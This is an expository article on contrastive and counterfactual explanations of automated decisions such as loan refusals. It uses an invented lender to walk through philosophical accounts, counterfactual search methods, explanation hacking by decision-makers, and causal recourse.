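# Contrastive Explanations of Automated Decisions: What They Reveal About Systematic Error

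## What is a contrastive explanation of an automated decision?

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this outcome rather than that one?" by citing what differs between the two cases. Philosophers developed the idea, mostly in the 1980s, to describe how people explain events to one another. In the 2010s computer scientists and lawyers began to apply it to automated decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or whom to invite to a job interview, which an organisation leaves wholly or largely to software. Much of that software is too complicated for the people it affects to follow, but a contrastive explanation can give them useful information without explaining how the code works.

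In the simplest case, an automated system receives facts about a person, called the inputs, and a model combines them into a score. The model may be a one-line formula or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The decision depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. The decision-maker, the organisation that uses the system and answers for its decisions, sets that threshold. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The mechanism is the set of internal steps that turn the inputs into a decision.

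An invented lender makes this concrete. Its model is small enough to check by hand, with all amounts in thousands of euros:

score = income − half of debt − 10 if the applicant lives in district 1

The lender approves applicants who score 30 or more. Ana has an income of 38 and a debt of 12, and she lives in district 1. She scores 38 − 6 − 10 = 22, so the lender refuses her.

Either of two changes would have reversed that decision. With 8 more income, Ana would have scored exactly 30. With the same income and debt but an address in another district, she would have scored 32. Her debt lowered her score by 6 points, but without it she would still have scored only 28. The debt therefore contributed to her rejection but was not, on its own, a difference-maker, meaning a factor that would have changed the outcome if it had been different.

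### Fact and foil

Ana's refusal is what philosophers call the fact, the outcome that occurred. The approval she hoped for is the foil, the outcome she compares it with. Alan Garfinkel used a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton to show how much an explanation depends on the foil. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. (Sutton never said this, according to the fact-checking site Snopes.) The reply explains why Sutton robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than living honestly.

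Bas van Fraassen, in *Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so he thought a theory of explanation has to begin with a theory of such questions. On his account, a why-question has a contrast class, which is a set of alternatives that includes the fact being explained, the only one that came true. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. "Because he was hungry" answers only the first question.

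Ana's question "why did you refuse me?" is just as open. She may be asking why she was refused rather than approved, why she was refused when her colleague was approved, or why she was refused now when she was approved two years ago. These match three types of contrast that Van Bouwel and Weber distinguished: within one object, between two objects, and within one object over time. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought the distinction to computer scientists. The three questions can have different answers. If the colleague has the same income and debt as Ana but lives across the district boundary, the district explains why only the colleague was approved. If Ana moved into district 1 last year and nothing else changed, the move explains why she was approved two years ago but refused now.

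People seldom state the foil, so whoever answers has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, tested how people make this guess, using 15 short scenes and 200 participants in four groups. One group picked the foil that a questioner had in mind. The other three judged, respectively, what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what did happen, and what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the chosen foils, at 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Given the same scenes, the language model GPT-5.2 agreed with the most common human choice in 10 of the 15. Even when a loan system can give only two outcomes, the foil may not be obvious. An applicant who suspects discrimination is comparing herself with other applicants, and an answer about how she could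 have reached the threshold may miss her question entirely.

The foil may add nothing to an explanation. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" means only "why P and not Q?". A lender, for example, cannot both refuse and approve the same loan application, so explaining the refusal seems to explain the lack of approval as well.

Peter Lipton replied in *Making a Difference* that many contrasts are between compatible events. We can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, even though Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting it too. We therefore cannot answer by explaining Smith's illness and adding that it ruled out Jones's. Even when the fact and the foil exclude each other, changing the foil can change the correct explanation. High altitude may explain why a runner who thrives on it beat one rival, but not why he beat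 another who also thrives on it. If the foil added nothing, whatever explained the first win would also explain the second.

Another of Lipton's examples bears more directly on Temple's "and". His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw a modern play last night rather than an old one, but not why he went out. If the contrastive question contained the plain one, it could not be easier to answer. Christopher Hitchcock later offered defenders of the plain question a reply, which is to treat the contrast as taking for granted that one of the two outcomes occurred and asking only why it was this one. This preserves part of Temple's position, but it means accepting that a good answer to a contrastive question may leave out much of what produced the fact. For automated decisions, that omission matters more than the dispute over the two questions. For example, "With 8 more income you would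 have been approved" is a correct answer to Ana that mentions neither her debt nor her district.

### What the answer has to cite

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, the many earlier events on which it depended. To explain why the event occurred rather than a foil, we give information about the part of that history that would not also have belonged to the foil's history, had the foil occurred. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the other cities, so it does not explain why he chose Melbourne.

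Lipton objected that Lewis's test accepts too many causes as explanations. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it would be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he went to one and not the other. The same problem arises with loans. Suppose the lender refuses Ana and approves her neighbour, who also lives in district 1 but earns 50. Ana's address was a cause of her refusal, and *her* address would not have been a cause of a refusal for the neighbour, so by Lewis's test it explains why the lender refused her and not the neighbour. But it doesn't explain the difference, because the neighbour lost the same 10 points for living in district 1.

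Lipton's alternative, the Difference Condition from *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), requires an actual difference between the cases. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to name something that caused P, and there must be no corresponding event among those that led to not-Q. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill only if Jones did not have syphilis. When Ana is compared with her neighbour, the condition rules out her address, because the neighbour has a corresponding one, and leaves income. The condition resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in everything except one circumstance and the effect. It also means that someone looking for bias who compares Ana only with other residents of district 1 will never discover that the district affects the decision.

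Lipton conceded that his condition was too simple. "Corresponding" needs a definition, since the fact that Cambridge sent no invitation is irrelevant to the choice between Monash and Oxford. Real cases usually differ in several ways. And some contrasts have no second case. When we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is only one thermometer. Ana's question about her own refusal also has no second case.

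He thought the second case is often a stand-in. We ask about Jones because we want to know how Smith's past would have differed had Smith stayed healthy, which nobody can observe. With a computer program, we can come close to comparing a case with itself by entering Ana's application again with one number changed, which is a large advantage over most human affairs. But the rerun only shows how the program responds to a different form. Determining whether Ana would keep the same income and debt if she really moved house takes a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable is produced by others.

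Lipton pointed out that the question "How would things have been different earlier, if the outcome had been different?" is badly indeterminate. If the lender had approved Ana, the question leaves open whether that would have been because she earned more or because she lived elsewhere. A specific foil helps by holding part of the past fixed. Comparing Ana with an approved applicant who has the same income and debt leaves district as the difference, while comparing her with one who has the same debt and district leaves income. Both explanations are true, and the person who chooses the comparison determines which one is given.

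We could instead give Ana the formula and her data, from which the refusal follows by arithmetic. With three inputs that would serve her well, since she could work out every contrast herself. In general, though, such a derivation is less helpful than one might expect. Lipton imagined a car belching black smoke, whose owner receives a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. Many of the causes it lists also cause the car to run normally, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running as it should.

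### Errors, remedies and scope

A lender's errors can be random or systematic. Suppose an applicant has Ana's income but lives in another district, and a clerk types the applicant's debt as 21 instead of 12. The score falls from 32 to 27.5, and the lender refuses someone it meant to approve. This error is random, because the next typing mistake could affect anyone and could raise the score. A systematic error recurs in one direction for a kind of case or a group. If residents of district 1 repay as reliably as other people with the same income and debt, the deduction of 10 is a systematic error that lowers every score in the district. It may also be discriminatory. Race and sex are protected attributes, which means the law forbids basing certain decisions on them. Where a district is home mainly to one ethnic group, an address can act as a proxy, an input that carries information about a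 protected attribute.

"Random" here means only that the errors form no pattern. The clerk's error still has a contrastive explanation, which is that the debt was mistyped. A system that drew lots among borderline applicants would be different, because Lewis argued that nobody can explain why a chance process gave one result rather than the other when the same history would have led up to either.

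A person who is refused can seek recourse or contest the decision. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances so that a future decision is favourable, as Ana would by earning 8 more. Contestation means challenging the past decision as wrong and asking for it to be reviewed or reversed. Someone seeking recourse takes the lender's rule as given, while someone contesting the decision may question the rule, the data, or how the lender applied the rule to the data.

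Explaining one decision is different from explaining a whole model. The statement that 8 more income would have brought approval is true of Ana but not of an applicant who scores 10. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) warned in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that a local explanation, which concerns a specific decision, is no evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy or acceptable.

Philosophers disagree about how far explanations of single cases add up to a general one. For Lewis, to explain a kind of event is to say what its many causal histories have in common, which suggests that enough individual explanations could be combined into a general one. Garfinkel, however, argued in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) that an account of how Joe came to earn $40,000 a year does not explain why incomes are unequal, and neither does a collection of such accounts for Joe, Jack and George.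 The pattern needs its own explanation, in terms of social structure. Stephen Turner, reviewing the book, found the idea of structural explanation too unclear to be interesting, though he thought the discussion of contrasts useful. Garfinkel's point about the question still holds despite that criticism. "Why did the lender refuse Ana?" and "Why does the lender refuse so many people in district 1?" have different foils, so an answer to the first may not answer the second.

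### Three aims for one explanation

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought contrasts into the debate on automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation is a contrastive explanation that specifies a change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. In the paper's example, a bank refused a customer a loan because her income was £30,000, but would have granted it if her income had been £45,000. The general form is that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if those variables had had specified other values.

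Wachter and colleagues adapted this form of explanation from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, in their account, a fact explains a system's decision if the system would not have made that decision without it. Such an explanation connects the decision to external facts about the person and doesn't describe the model's internal logic, so a company can give it without revealing trade secrets and a customer can understand it without technical training. For a large model, a computer searches for altered inputs that change the decision while staying as close as possible to the real ones.

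They set three aims for such explanations: to help a person understand why the system reached a decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what would have to change for a better result in future. The preprint uses the phrases "would need to change" and "closest possible world", which became "could be changed" and "close possible world" in the published version, *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* (2018). The later wording fits Ana's case better. She did not need 8,000 euros more income, since a different address would also have been enough, and there is no obvious way to tell whether the extra income or a move across the district boundary is the smaller change.

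Ana's case also shows that an explanation can serve one of the aims without serving the others. The income contrast gives her a target for her next application. But if the lender has her income right, it gives her nothing to dispute, and she may leave believing that the refusal was about money alone. The district contrast gives her a reason to object, but the only change it suggests is moving house. Wachter and colleagues recognized that a single counterfactual could be too narrow and recommended offering several. A lender that sends Ana only one has to choose between the two contrasts, and it is far from clear that any one explanation could help her understand the decision, contest it and change the next one.

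## How is a counterfactual explanation found, and who chooses among the many?

Ana's lender can find both of her contrasts with pencil and paper. For a model with millions of adjustable numbers, a computer has to search for contrasts, and someone has to specify what it should look for. Training a model usually means adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs match known answers for a fixed set of examples. To find a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues proposed keeping the model fixed and adjusting the person's data until the output matches the desired one.

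### The search formula

The program looks for the altered data, x′, that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In Ana's case, x is her real application, f(x′) is the score the model gives to an altered one, and y′ is the score she needs, 30. The squared term is a penalty for missing that score, and for her real application it is (22 − 30)² = 64. The term d is the distance between the altered application and the real one, so it is zero if nothing changes and grows with every change. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to d.

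Distance needs a common unit because features (inputs such as income) are measured in different units, such as euros of income and years in a job. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD, and add the results. The MAD measures how much a feature typically varies among the people in the data. Suppose five past applicants had incomes of 22, 30, 40, 48 and 70. The median is 40, the incomes differ from it by 18, 10, 0, 8 and 30, and the median of those differences, the MAD, is 10. If the richest applicant had earned 700 instead of 70, the MAD would still be 10, which is one reason to use it rather than the standard deviation.

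With that MAD, adding 8 to income gives a distance of 0.8. For now, we ignore the district and assume that the MAD of debt is 8. If λ is 0.01, the sum is smallest when only 3 is added to Ana's income, which gives a score of 25 and another refusal. If λ is 0.1, the best addition is 7.5, and if λ is 1, it is 7.95. The program therefore solves the problem repeatedly with increasing values of λ and stops when the score is close enough to 30. It leaves the debt unchanged because gaining a point by reducing debt adds 0.25 to the distance, while gaining one by raising income adds only 0.1.

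The district is harder to fit in. A computer would record it as 1 for residents of district 1 and 0 for everyone else. If most applicants live elsewhere, the median is 0, more than half of the gaps are 0, and so the MAD is 0 too. The formula then divides by zero, so someone has to set the cost of changing district in another way. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, a benchmark that compares 14 search methods on 18 datasets, combine ordinary distance for numbers with a count of the categories that changed. (The squared penalty also needs an adjustment. A different address would give Ana 32 points, and the formula as written charges for overshooting as well as for falling short. A lender interested only in approval would drop the penalty for any score of 30 or more.)

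Suppose the lender counts a change of district as a distance of 1. The extra income is closer, at 0.8, so the explanation Ana receives cites her income. Now suppose a second lender refuses Ana using the same scoring formula, but its past applicants have more similar incomes, with a MAD of 5. For that lender, an income increase of 8 is at a distance of 1.6, so the change of district is closer and the explanation cites her address. The two explanations differ only because the incomes of the lenders' past applicants are spread differently.

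Wachter and colleagues showed how much the distance measure matters using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. They asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average grade. One student had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distances, the search returned a GPA of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and an LSAT score of 20.6. GPAs span a much smaller range than LSAT scores, so this jump in GPA counted as a small change. With distances scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the GPA stayed at 2.7 and the LSAT score rose to 34.9.

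### What later methods add

The MAD-scaled version also changed fewer features, a property called sparsity. It adds up absolute changes, which tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, while squaring the changes tends to spread it over many. With unscaled squared distances and her district held fixed, Ana would learn that she needed 6.4 more income and 3.2 less debt. That is as true as "8 more income" but harder to remember, and for a model with 200 inputs, such an explanation would list too many changes to be useful.

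A list of near-identical suggestions would not help the applicant much either. DiCE, a method by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, searches for several explanations at once and favours sets whose members differ. The income contrast and the district contrast together would score well on diversity, unlike a set containing "8 more income" and "7.5 more income and 1 less debt". The applicant can then choose the change that suits her, because she knows things about her own life that the lender doesn't.

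Ustun, Spangher and Liu restricted the search to features that a person can change. No one can become ten years younger, for example, so their method rules out such changes before the search begins. It treats the rest of the search as a constraint problem, which a solver can solve exactly. In *RecourseBench*, a comparison of 27 methods in six families, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) note that solvers of this kind guarantee the best solution that satisfies every constraint, but often become impractically slow on deep models or large datasets. Methods that follow the model's gradient (the direction in which its output changes fastest), including DiCE and the original formula, are fast but can return combinations of features that no real person has.

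A plausibility requirement is meant to exclude combinations like the grade-point average of 8.4. Some methods measure how common the altered data would be among real people and avoid rare combinations. FACE, by Poyiadzi and colleagues, looks for a path towards real people who received the desired outcome, so its suggestions can be only as varied as the historical data. Other methods search within a compressed representation of the data that a neural network has learned, fit a simple approximation to the model near the person's case, or try many altered inputs and observe the results. Researchers currently compare these methods in benchmarks, but those comparisons don't show which methods lenders use.

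Most of the methods that Furman and colleagues tested on single cases had perfect validity, meaning that the altered data always produced the desired outcome. Finding a true contrast is therefore mostly a solved problem, and the methods differ in which one they find.

### Many true explanations of one decision

Ana's formula has only three inputs, but it allows infinitely many counterfactual explanations. The lender would have approved her with 8 more income, with 5 more income and 6 less debt, with 2 more income and no debt, or with an address in another district. Some authors call this multiplicity of explanations the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The explanations are all correct and concern one decision by one model, whereas in predictive multiplicity, equally accurate models disagree about the same person.

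In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), ten counterfactual algorithms gave widely varying accounts of what a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset would have to change. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, say that thousands or more counterfactuals are available for one decision by a complex model.

A rule for ranking the candidates reduces them to one, but there are many reasonable rules. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with five candidates. The applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. If the rule is to change the fewest features, she learns that the lender would have accepted a man earning €28,000. If the rule is to choose the smallest distance after rescaling, a standard measure, she learns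 that she needed to earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older. The distances are 1.025 for the explanation about her job and 1.044 for the one that mentions her sex. Because of this two per cent difference, she doesn't learn that the lender would have accepted a man earning €28,000, which is what she would most want to know.

### What the choice takes for granted

Someone who wanted only to help the applicant would still have to guess a great deal. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identified four assumptions that must hold for such explanations to be useful.

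One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. In their example, a lender scores people on income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment resets to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise, his length of employment grows too, so he needs a smaller raise than the lender told him. To predict such side effects, the lender would need a causal model of how one feature affects another.

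Another assumption is that data about past applicants can put different features on a common scale. In one lender's data, a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in a competitor's, to $10,000. Neither rate reflects the effort, time or opportunities a particular applicant would have to give up to gain the year or the money. Barocas and colleagues suggest basing the scale on those sacrifices instead, but point out that they vary from person to person and that applicants may struggle to describe all their constraints.

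Applicants also usually have other concerns besides the loan. A man who wants to change jobs for better health insurance will not stay where he is because a lender told him to build up his length of employment. An explanation can also harm an applicant by leaving out a factor. If it tells a woman only to earn more and owe less, she may change jobs without knowing that her length of employment counted.

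The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, responds to each feature in one direction only, and has just two outcomes. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant may reach her target after it has moved. This is why Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat an explanation as a promise. A model may also favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target is worse off. Finally, lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so an applicant who follows advice on how to get a loan may get one with a high interest rate.

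A lender could better guess which explanation would help an applicant if it knew more about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender that collected all of this to respect her choices would invade the privacy on which those choices partly depend. The lender can also choose an explanation that serves its own interests, for instance by telling her how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most.

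### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give a name to choosing explanations in this way. They imagine a 65-year-old whose application for a bank loan fails. Two counterfactuals are true of the decision:

- Had the applicant been five to ten years younger, the bank would have granted the loan.
- Had the applicant owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more, the bank would have granted the loan.

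In their example, age weighed most heavily in the decision, and the counterfactual about age, which they call the retirement counterfactual, was the closest to the decision boundary. The applicant can't change their age, but this counterfactual shows what the bank held against them and may give them grounds for a legal complaint. The debt counterfactual gives the applicant something to work towards but leaves out age, so a bank that sends only that one can omit the most heavily weighted factor without saying anything false.

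Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it produces a statistically significant result. A company searching through thousands of counterfactuals can similarly keep adjusting its method until the explanation suits it, perhaps without intending to deceive, and it can give different explanations to customers and regulators. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding, a view that needs its own defence.

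One might object that the example assumes its answer by stipulating which feature mattered most. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that closeness to a decision boundary has no agreed measure, so a bank could reply that the debt counterfactual was closest by its own measure. But that reply makes the problem worse, because if no measure is correct, nothing in the mathematics prevents the bank from using whichever measure keeps age out of its letters.

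A better defence of the bank is that loan applicants usually want to get the loan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people need to know how to reverse decisions in order to plan their lives, and the debt counterfactual is more useful for that purpose. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer with the example of a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer broke regulations by using flammable materials. The fire might not have spread if the tenants had kept no books or furniture along the walls and had installed several fountain walls. A landlord who offered this as the explanation would be telling the tenants something they could do, but would also be shifting the blame to them. The comparison is deliberately silly, and a bank's interest in a customer's debts is usually legitimate. But the example shows that advice on what a person could change presupposes that the rule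 itself is acceptable, which someone contesting a decision may want to dispute.

For Ana, a filter for changeable features can have the same effect without any bad intentions. Suppose the lender's engineers reasonably decide that nobody should have to move house to get a loan, and mark the district as fixed. Every explanation the program can now return has the form "income higher by a and debt lower by b", where a plus half of b is at least 8. There are still infinitely many of these, but asking for a diverse set doesn't help, because they all leave out the district, which is the contrast Ana would need to challenge the decision.

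Race, sex and age are protected attributes, and they are also among the features that loan applicants are least able to change. If a model uses one of them directly, a filter that keeps only changeable features will remove it from the explanation first. Barocas and colleagues warned that explanations built around what is easiest to change might conceal a decision that depended largely on race, and might persuade people that the outcome had been under their control. A filtered explanation that doesn't mention a protected attribute is therefore no evidence that the model ignored it.

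A lender can easily fix this particular fault by running the search twice, once with the filter for applicants who want to try again, and once without it for applicants who want to know whether to object. But Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse has a more developed literature than contestation, with formal definitions and technical tools, so a lender that installs a ready-made method may well get one designed for recourse. Even the unfiltered search needs a distance measure, and the wrong one could again leave the district out of the explanation.

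A decision-maker can also mislead people deliberately through the choice of explanation, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving any explanation other than the one ranked highest by a rule fixed in advance. They tested whether auditors with three different levels of access could detect it, and found that even those who could see the whole procedure had extremely limited success. Explanations often varied more between reasonable methods than they did because of cherry-picking, so the cherry-picked ones looked statistically like any others. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend a standardised, reproducible procedure rather than relying on auditors to catch abuses afterwards.

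Barocas and colleagues ask that decision-makers, at a minimum, disclose how they generate their explanations. Other researchers would give people several explanations or let them explore changes, as Huang and Grote propose in a limited form. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough true counterfactuals could let an outsider reconstruct the model, and companies that chose this kind of explanation to protect their trade secrets are unlikely to agree to provide more of them. Disclosing the method reveals much less about the model. If the lender had to tell Ana that its search held her district fixed, she would at least know which comparison to ask for.

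## What does a causal model add to the comparison?

Ben has the same income and debt as Ana, but he lives outside district 1, which is coded as district 0. He scores 32, and the lender approves him. With only three inputs, it is easy to see without a theory that their addresses explain the different outcomes. A theory becomes useful when two applicants differ in many ways, or when changing one thing about a person would change other things too. Structural causal models are the usual tool for both problems.

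### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model contains two kinds of variables. Outside (exogenous) variables get their values from factors that the model leaves out. Each inside (endogenous) variable has an equation that computes it from other variables. For the lender, the inside variables are income, debt, district, score and decision. The lender's formula is the equation for the score, and its rule of approving scores of 30 or more is the equation for the decision.

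The outside variables are whatever in Ana's life led her to earn 38, owe 12 and live in district 1. Once they have values, the equations determine every other variable, as long as no variable depends on itself through a loop.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and recomputing the rest. Changing one number on Ana's form and running the program again is an intervention. An intervention affects only what comes later in the chain of equations, so if a clerk overwrote Ana's score with 30, she would get the loan but her income would still be 38.

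### Actual causes

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, used such models to define an actual cause, which is a cause of one particular event, such as Ana's refusal. (That smoking causes cancer is a claim about a kind of event.) Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later simplified the definition. In the simplified version, a set of values is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

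- The values and the event both occurred.
- With different values for the same variables, the event would not have occurred. In checking this, we may hold any other variables at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Ana's income and her address are each an actual cause of her refusal. Her debt is not, because changing it alone would not have changed the decision. Income and debt together fail the third condition, because income is enough by itself. Ana's refusal has infinitely many counterfactual explanations, but only these two actual causes. The definition identifies which variables are causes, but not how much any of them would have to change.

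Halpern's definition lets us hold other variables fixed to handle cases where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores below 30 and checks the tax records of everyone else. Ana's tax record is missing. If her income had been 8 higher, she would have passed the first stage and failed the second, so more income alone would not have got her the loan. Yet the lender refused her because of her low score and never looked at her tax record. Halpern's definition correctly identifies this cause because we can raise Ana's income while holding fixed the fact that no tax check counted against her. If Ana wants to apply again, she also needs to know about the tax record, so a correct explanation of the refusal may be incomplete as advice.

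Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts of causation, but also mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them. Verdicts also depend on how someone sets up the model. Suppose the lender's form accepts no income above 45. No permitted income would then get Ana approved on its own, but an income of 45 with a debt of 10 would, so income and debt together become an actual cause, even though nothing about Ana or the scoring formula has changed. Halpern and Pearl accept this consequence. On their definition, a causal claim is true only relative to a model, and they think people who disagree should argue about which model represents the world better. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, add that people can agree on the equations and still disagree about the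 causes.

### An imagined foil or a second real case

Tim Miller wrote the survey that brought philosophers' work on contrasts to computer scientists. His 2021 paper, *Contrastive Explanation*, which shares its title with Lipton's, combines Halpern's definition with Lipton's Difference Condition. Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", which compares what happened with an imagined foil, from "Why P here but Q there?", which compares two actual outcomes.

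The answer to either question is a pair of values for the same variable or variables, one value from each side of the comparison. For "why P rather than Q?", the pair has to satisfy these conditions:

- The first value is an actual cause of the fact, or part of one.
- The foil did not occur.
- There is an imagined situation, possible under the equations, in which the foil occurs and the second value is an actual cause of it, or part of one.
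- The two sides have no value in common, which is Miller's version of the Difference Condition.
- The pair includes every variable that meets the other conditions.

Miller illustrates this with a program that classifies small creatures by their features. It labels something a bee if it has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes but no stinger and only two wings. All five features are actual causes of the label "bee", since the program returns "unknown" if any of them is wrong. But an explanation of why the label is "bee" rather than "fly" should cite only the stinger and the wings.

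The definition allows both the pair "income 38, income 46" and the pair "district 1, district 0" as answers to Ana's question, "why refused rather than approved?" It doesn't rank them, so it gets us no further than the previous section did in choosing between them.

A second real case narrows the answer. In "why P here but Q there?", the foil actually occurred, to someone else, so nobody has to imagine a situation in which it does. The first value in the explanatory pair must be a cause of Ana's refusal, and the second a cause of Ben's approval. Ana's refusal was caused by her income and her district. Ben's approval was caused by his income, his debt and his district, since the lender would have refused him if his income had been low enough, his debt high enough or his address in district 1. Income is a cause of both decisions, but it has the same value in both cases, so the Difference Condition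 removes it. Debt is ruled out because it isn't a cause of Ana's refusal. The only pair left is "district 1, district 0".

This works because Ben is so similar to Ana. Suppose the lender compares her instead with Carla, who has the same debt, earns 48 and lives in district 0. Carla scores 42. In district 1 she would have scored 32 and still been approved, so her district is not an actual cause of her approval. Miller's definition therefore gives income as the only answer, even though the two women live in different districts and Ana's district was a cause of her refusal. Lipton's original wording would also allow district as an answer, because it requires only a cause of Ana's refusal that has no counterpart in Carla's history. If a lender can choose whom to compare Ana with, it can therefore avoid discussing districts and still answer her question correctly by Miller's standard.

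The second case can also be the same person under a different model. Suppose the lender approved Ana two years ago and has since added the deduction for district 1, while her income, debt and address have stayed the same. Nothing in her data explains why the decision changed. Miller's general definition allows the pair to include equations as well as values, so the explanation is the old scoring formula paired with the new one.

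In 2021 Miller knew of no research on explainable AI that addressed questions about two real cases, though people do ask such questions. He cites a study by Wang and colleagues of clinicians who used a diagnostic system in intensive care. Some wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs, whether or not the diagnosis was the same.

Miller also distinguishes a cause from an explanation, which must tell people something they did not already know. In the basic version of his definition, the person knows the equations and is unsure of the facts. Loan applicants are usually in the opposite position. Ana knows where she lives, but she doesn't know that the lender deducts 10 points for living there.

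### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The equations so far describe the lender's software, so the lender can check them by running it. They do not show how Ana's income, debt and address affect one another, because all three values come from outside the model.

Miller makes the same point about his program. Having eight legs does not make an animal a spider, because its genes both give it eight legs and make it a spider. But the legs do cause the program to label it a spider. A causal model in which the legs determine the label is therefore correct for the program, even though it would be wrong as an explanation of why the animal is a spider.

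What Ana should do depends partly on how the lender's program works, such as whether its formula penalises her address. It also depends on facts about the world, such as whether she would pay off some of her debt if she earned more, or pay a higher rent if she moved.

Influences outside the program can also matter to someone looking for discrimination. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, describe a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of an online shop that set its prices by how far customers lived from competitors' stores. Income was not an input, but people who lived further away tended to be poorer, so poorer customers paid more. A model of the pricing software alone would contain no variable for income. To represent its influence, someone has to add an equation for how income affects where people live.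 (Adding race or sex in the same way is more controversial, because it's unclear what changing them would mean.)

### Causal recourse

The lender told Ana that she needed 8 more units of income, which is true if nothing else changes. But suppose she uses half of any raise to pay off debt. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, treat such advice as an intervention and calculate its effects in three steps that Pearl devised.

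They begin with abduction, which means using the person's actual data to work out the values of the outside variables. The equation for Ana's debt is

debt = u − half of income

where u stands for everything else that affects what she owes. Since 12 = u − 19, her u is 31. The next step, action, is to set her income to 38 + a. The last is prediction, which recomputes everything that depends on income while keeping u at 31. Her debt becomes 12 − a/2, and her score is

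(38 + a) − ½(12 − a/2) − 10 = 22 + 1.25a

This reaches 30 when a is 6.4, so Ana needs 6.4 more income, not 8, and her debt will fall by 3.2 without further effort. The squared-distance search in the previous section gave the same two numbers, but as two separate changes she would have to make.

The lender's explanation can also understate the change she needs. If a better-paid job meant buying a car on credit, so that each extra unit of income added half a unit of debt, her score would rise by only 0.75 points per unit of income. If she earned the 8 more units that the lender asked for, she would score 28 and be refused again. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, following a counterfactual explanation is certain to produce the data it describes only if the features a person changes do not affect her other features. They also suggest calling such explanations contrastive rather than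 counterfactual, because the usual search for them ignores cause and effect.

Their approach also distinguishes features a person can change directly from those that can change only indirectly. People can't directly change their credit score, for example, but it can improve because they save more. A filter that keeps only features people can act on should therefore still allow other features to change as a result.

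Karimi and colleagues tried the method on a dataset of German borrowers, using a small model of how sex, age, loan size and repayment period are related. For a 32-year-old man, the ordinary search produced the advice to wait six years. The causal search produced the advice to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the ordinary advice required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal advice under one type of predictor and 65 per cent more under another. The researchers measured effort with their own formula and predicted the effects of the advice with equations they fitted to the data. No borrower followed the advice, so the figures show how much effort a causal model can save if it is correct.

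### Necessity and sufficiency

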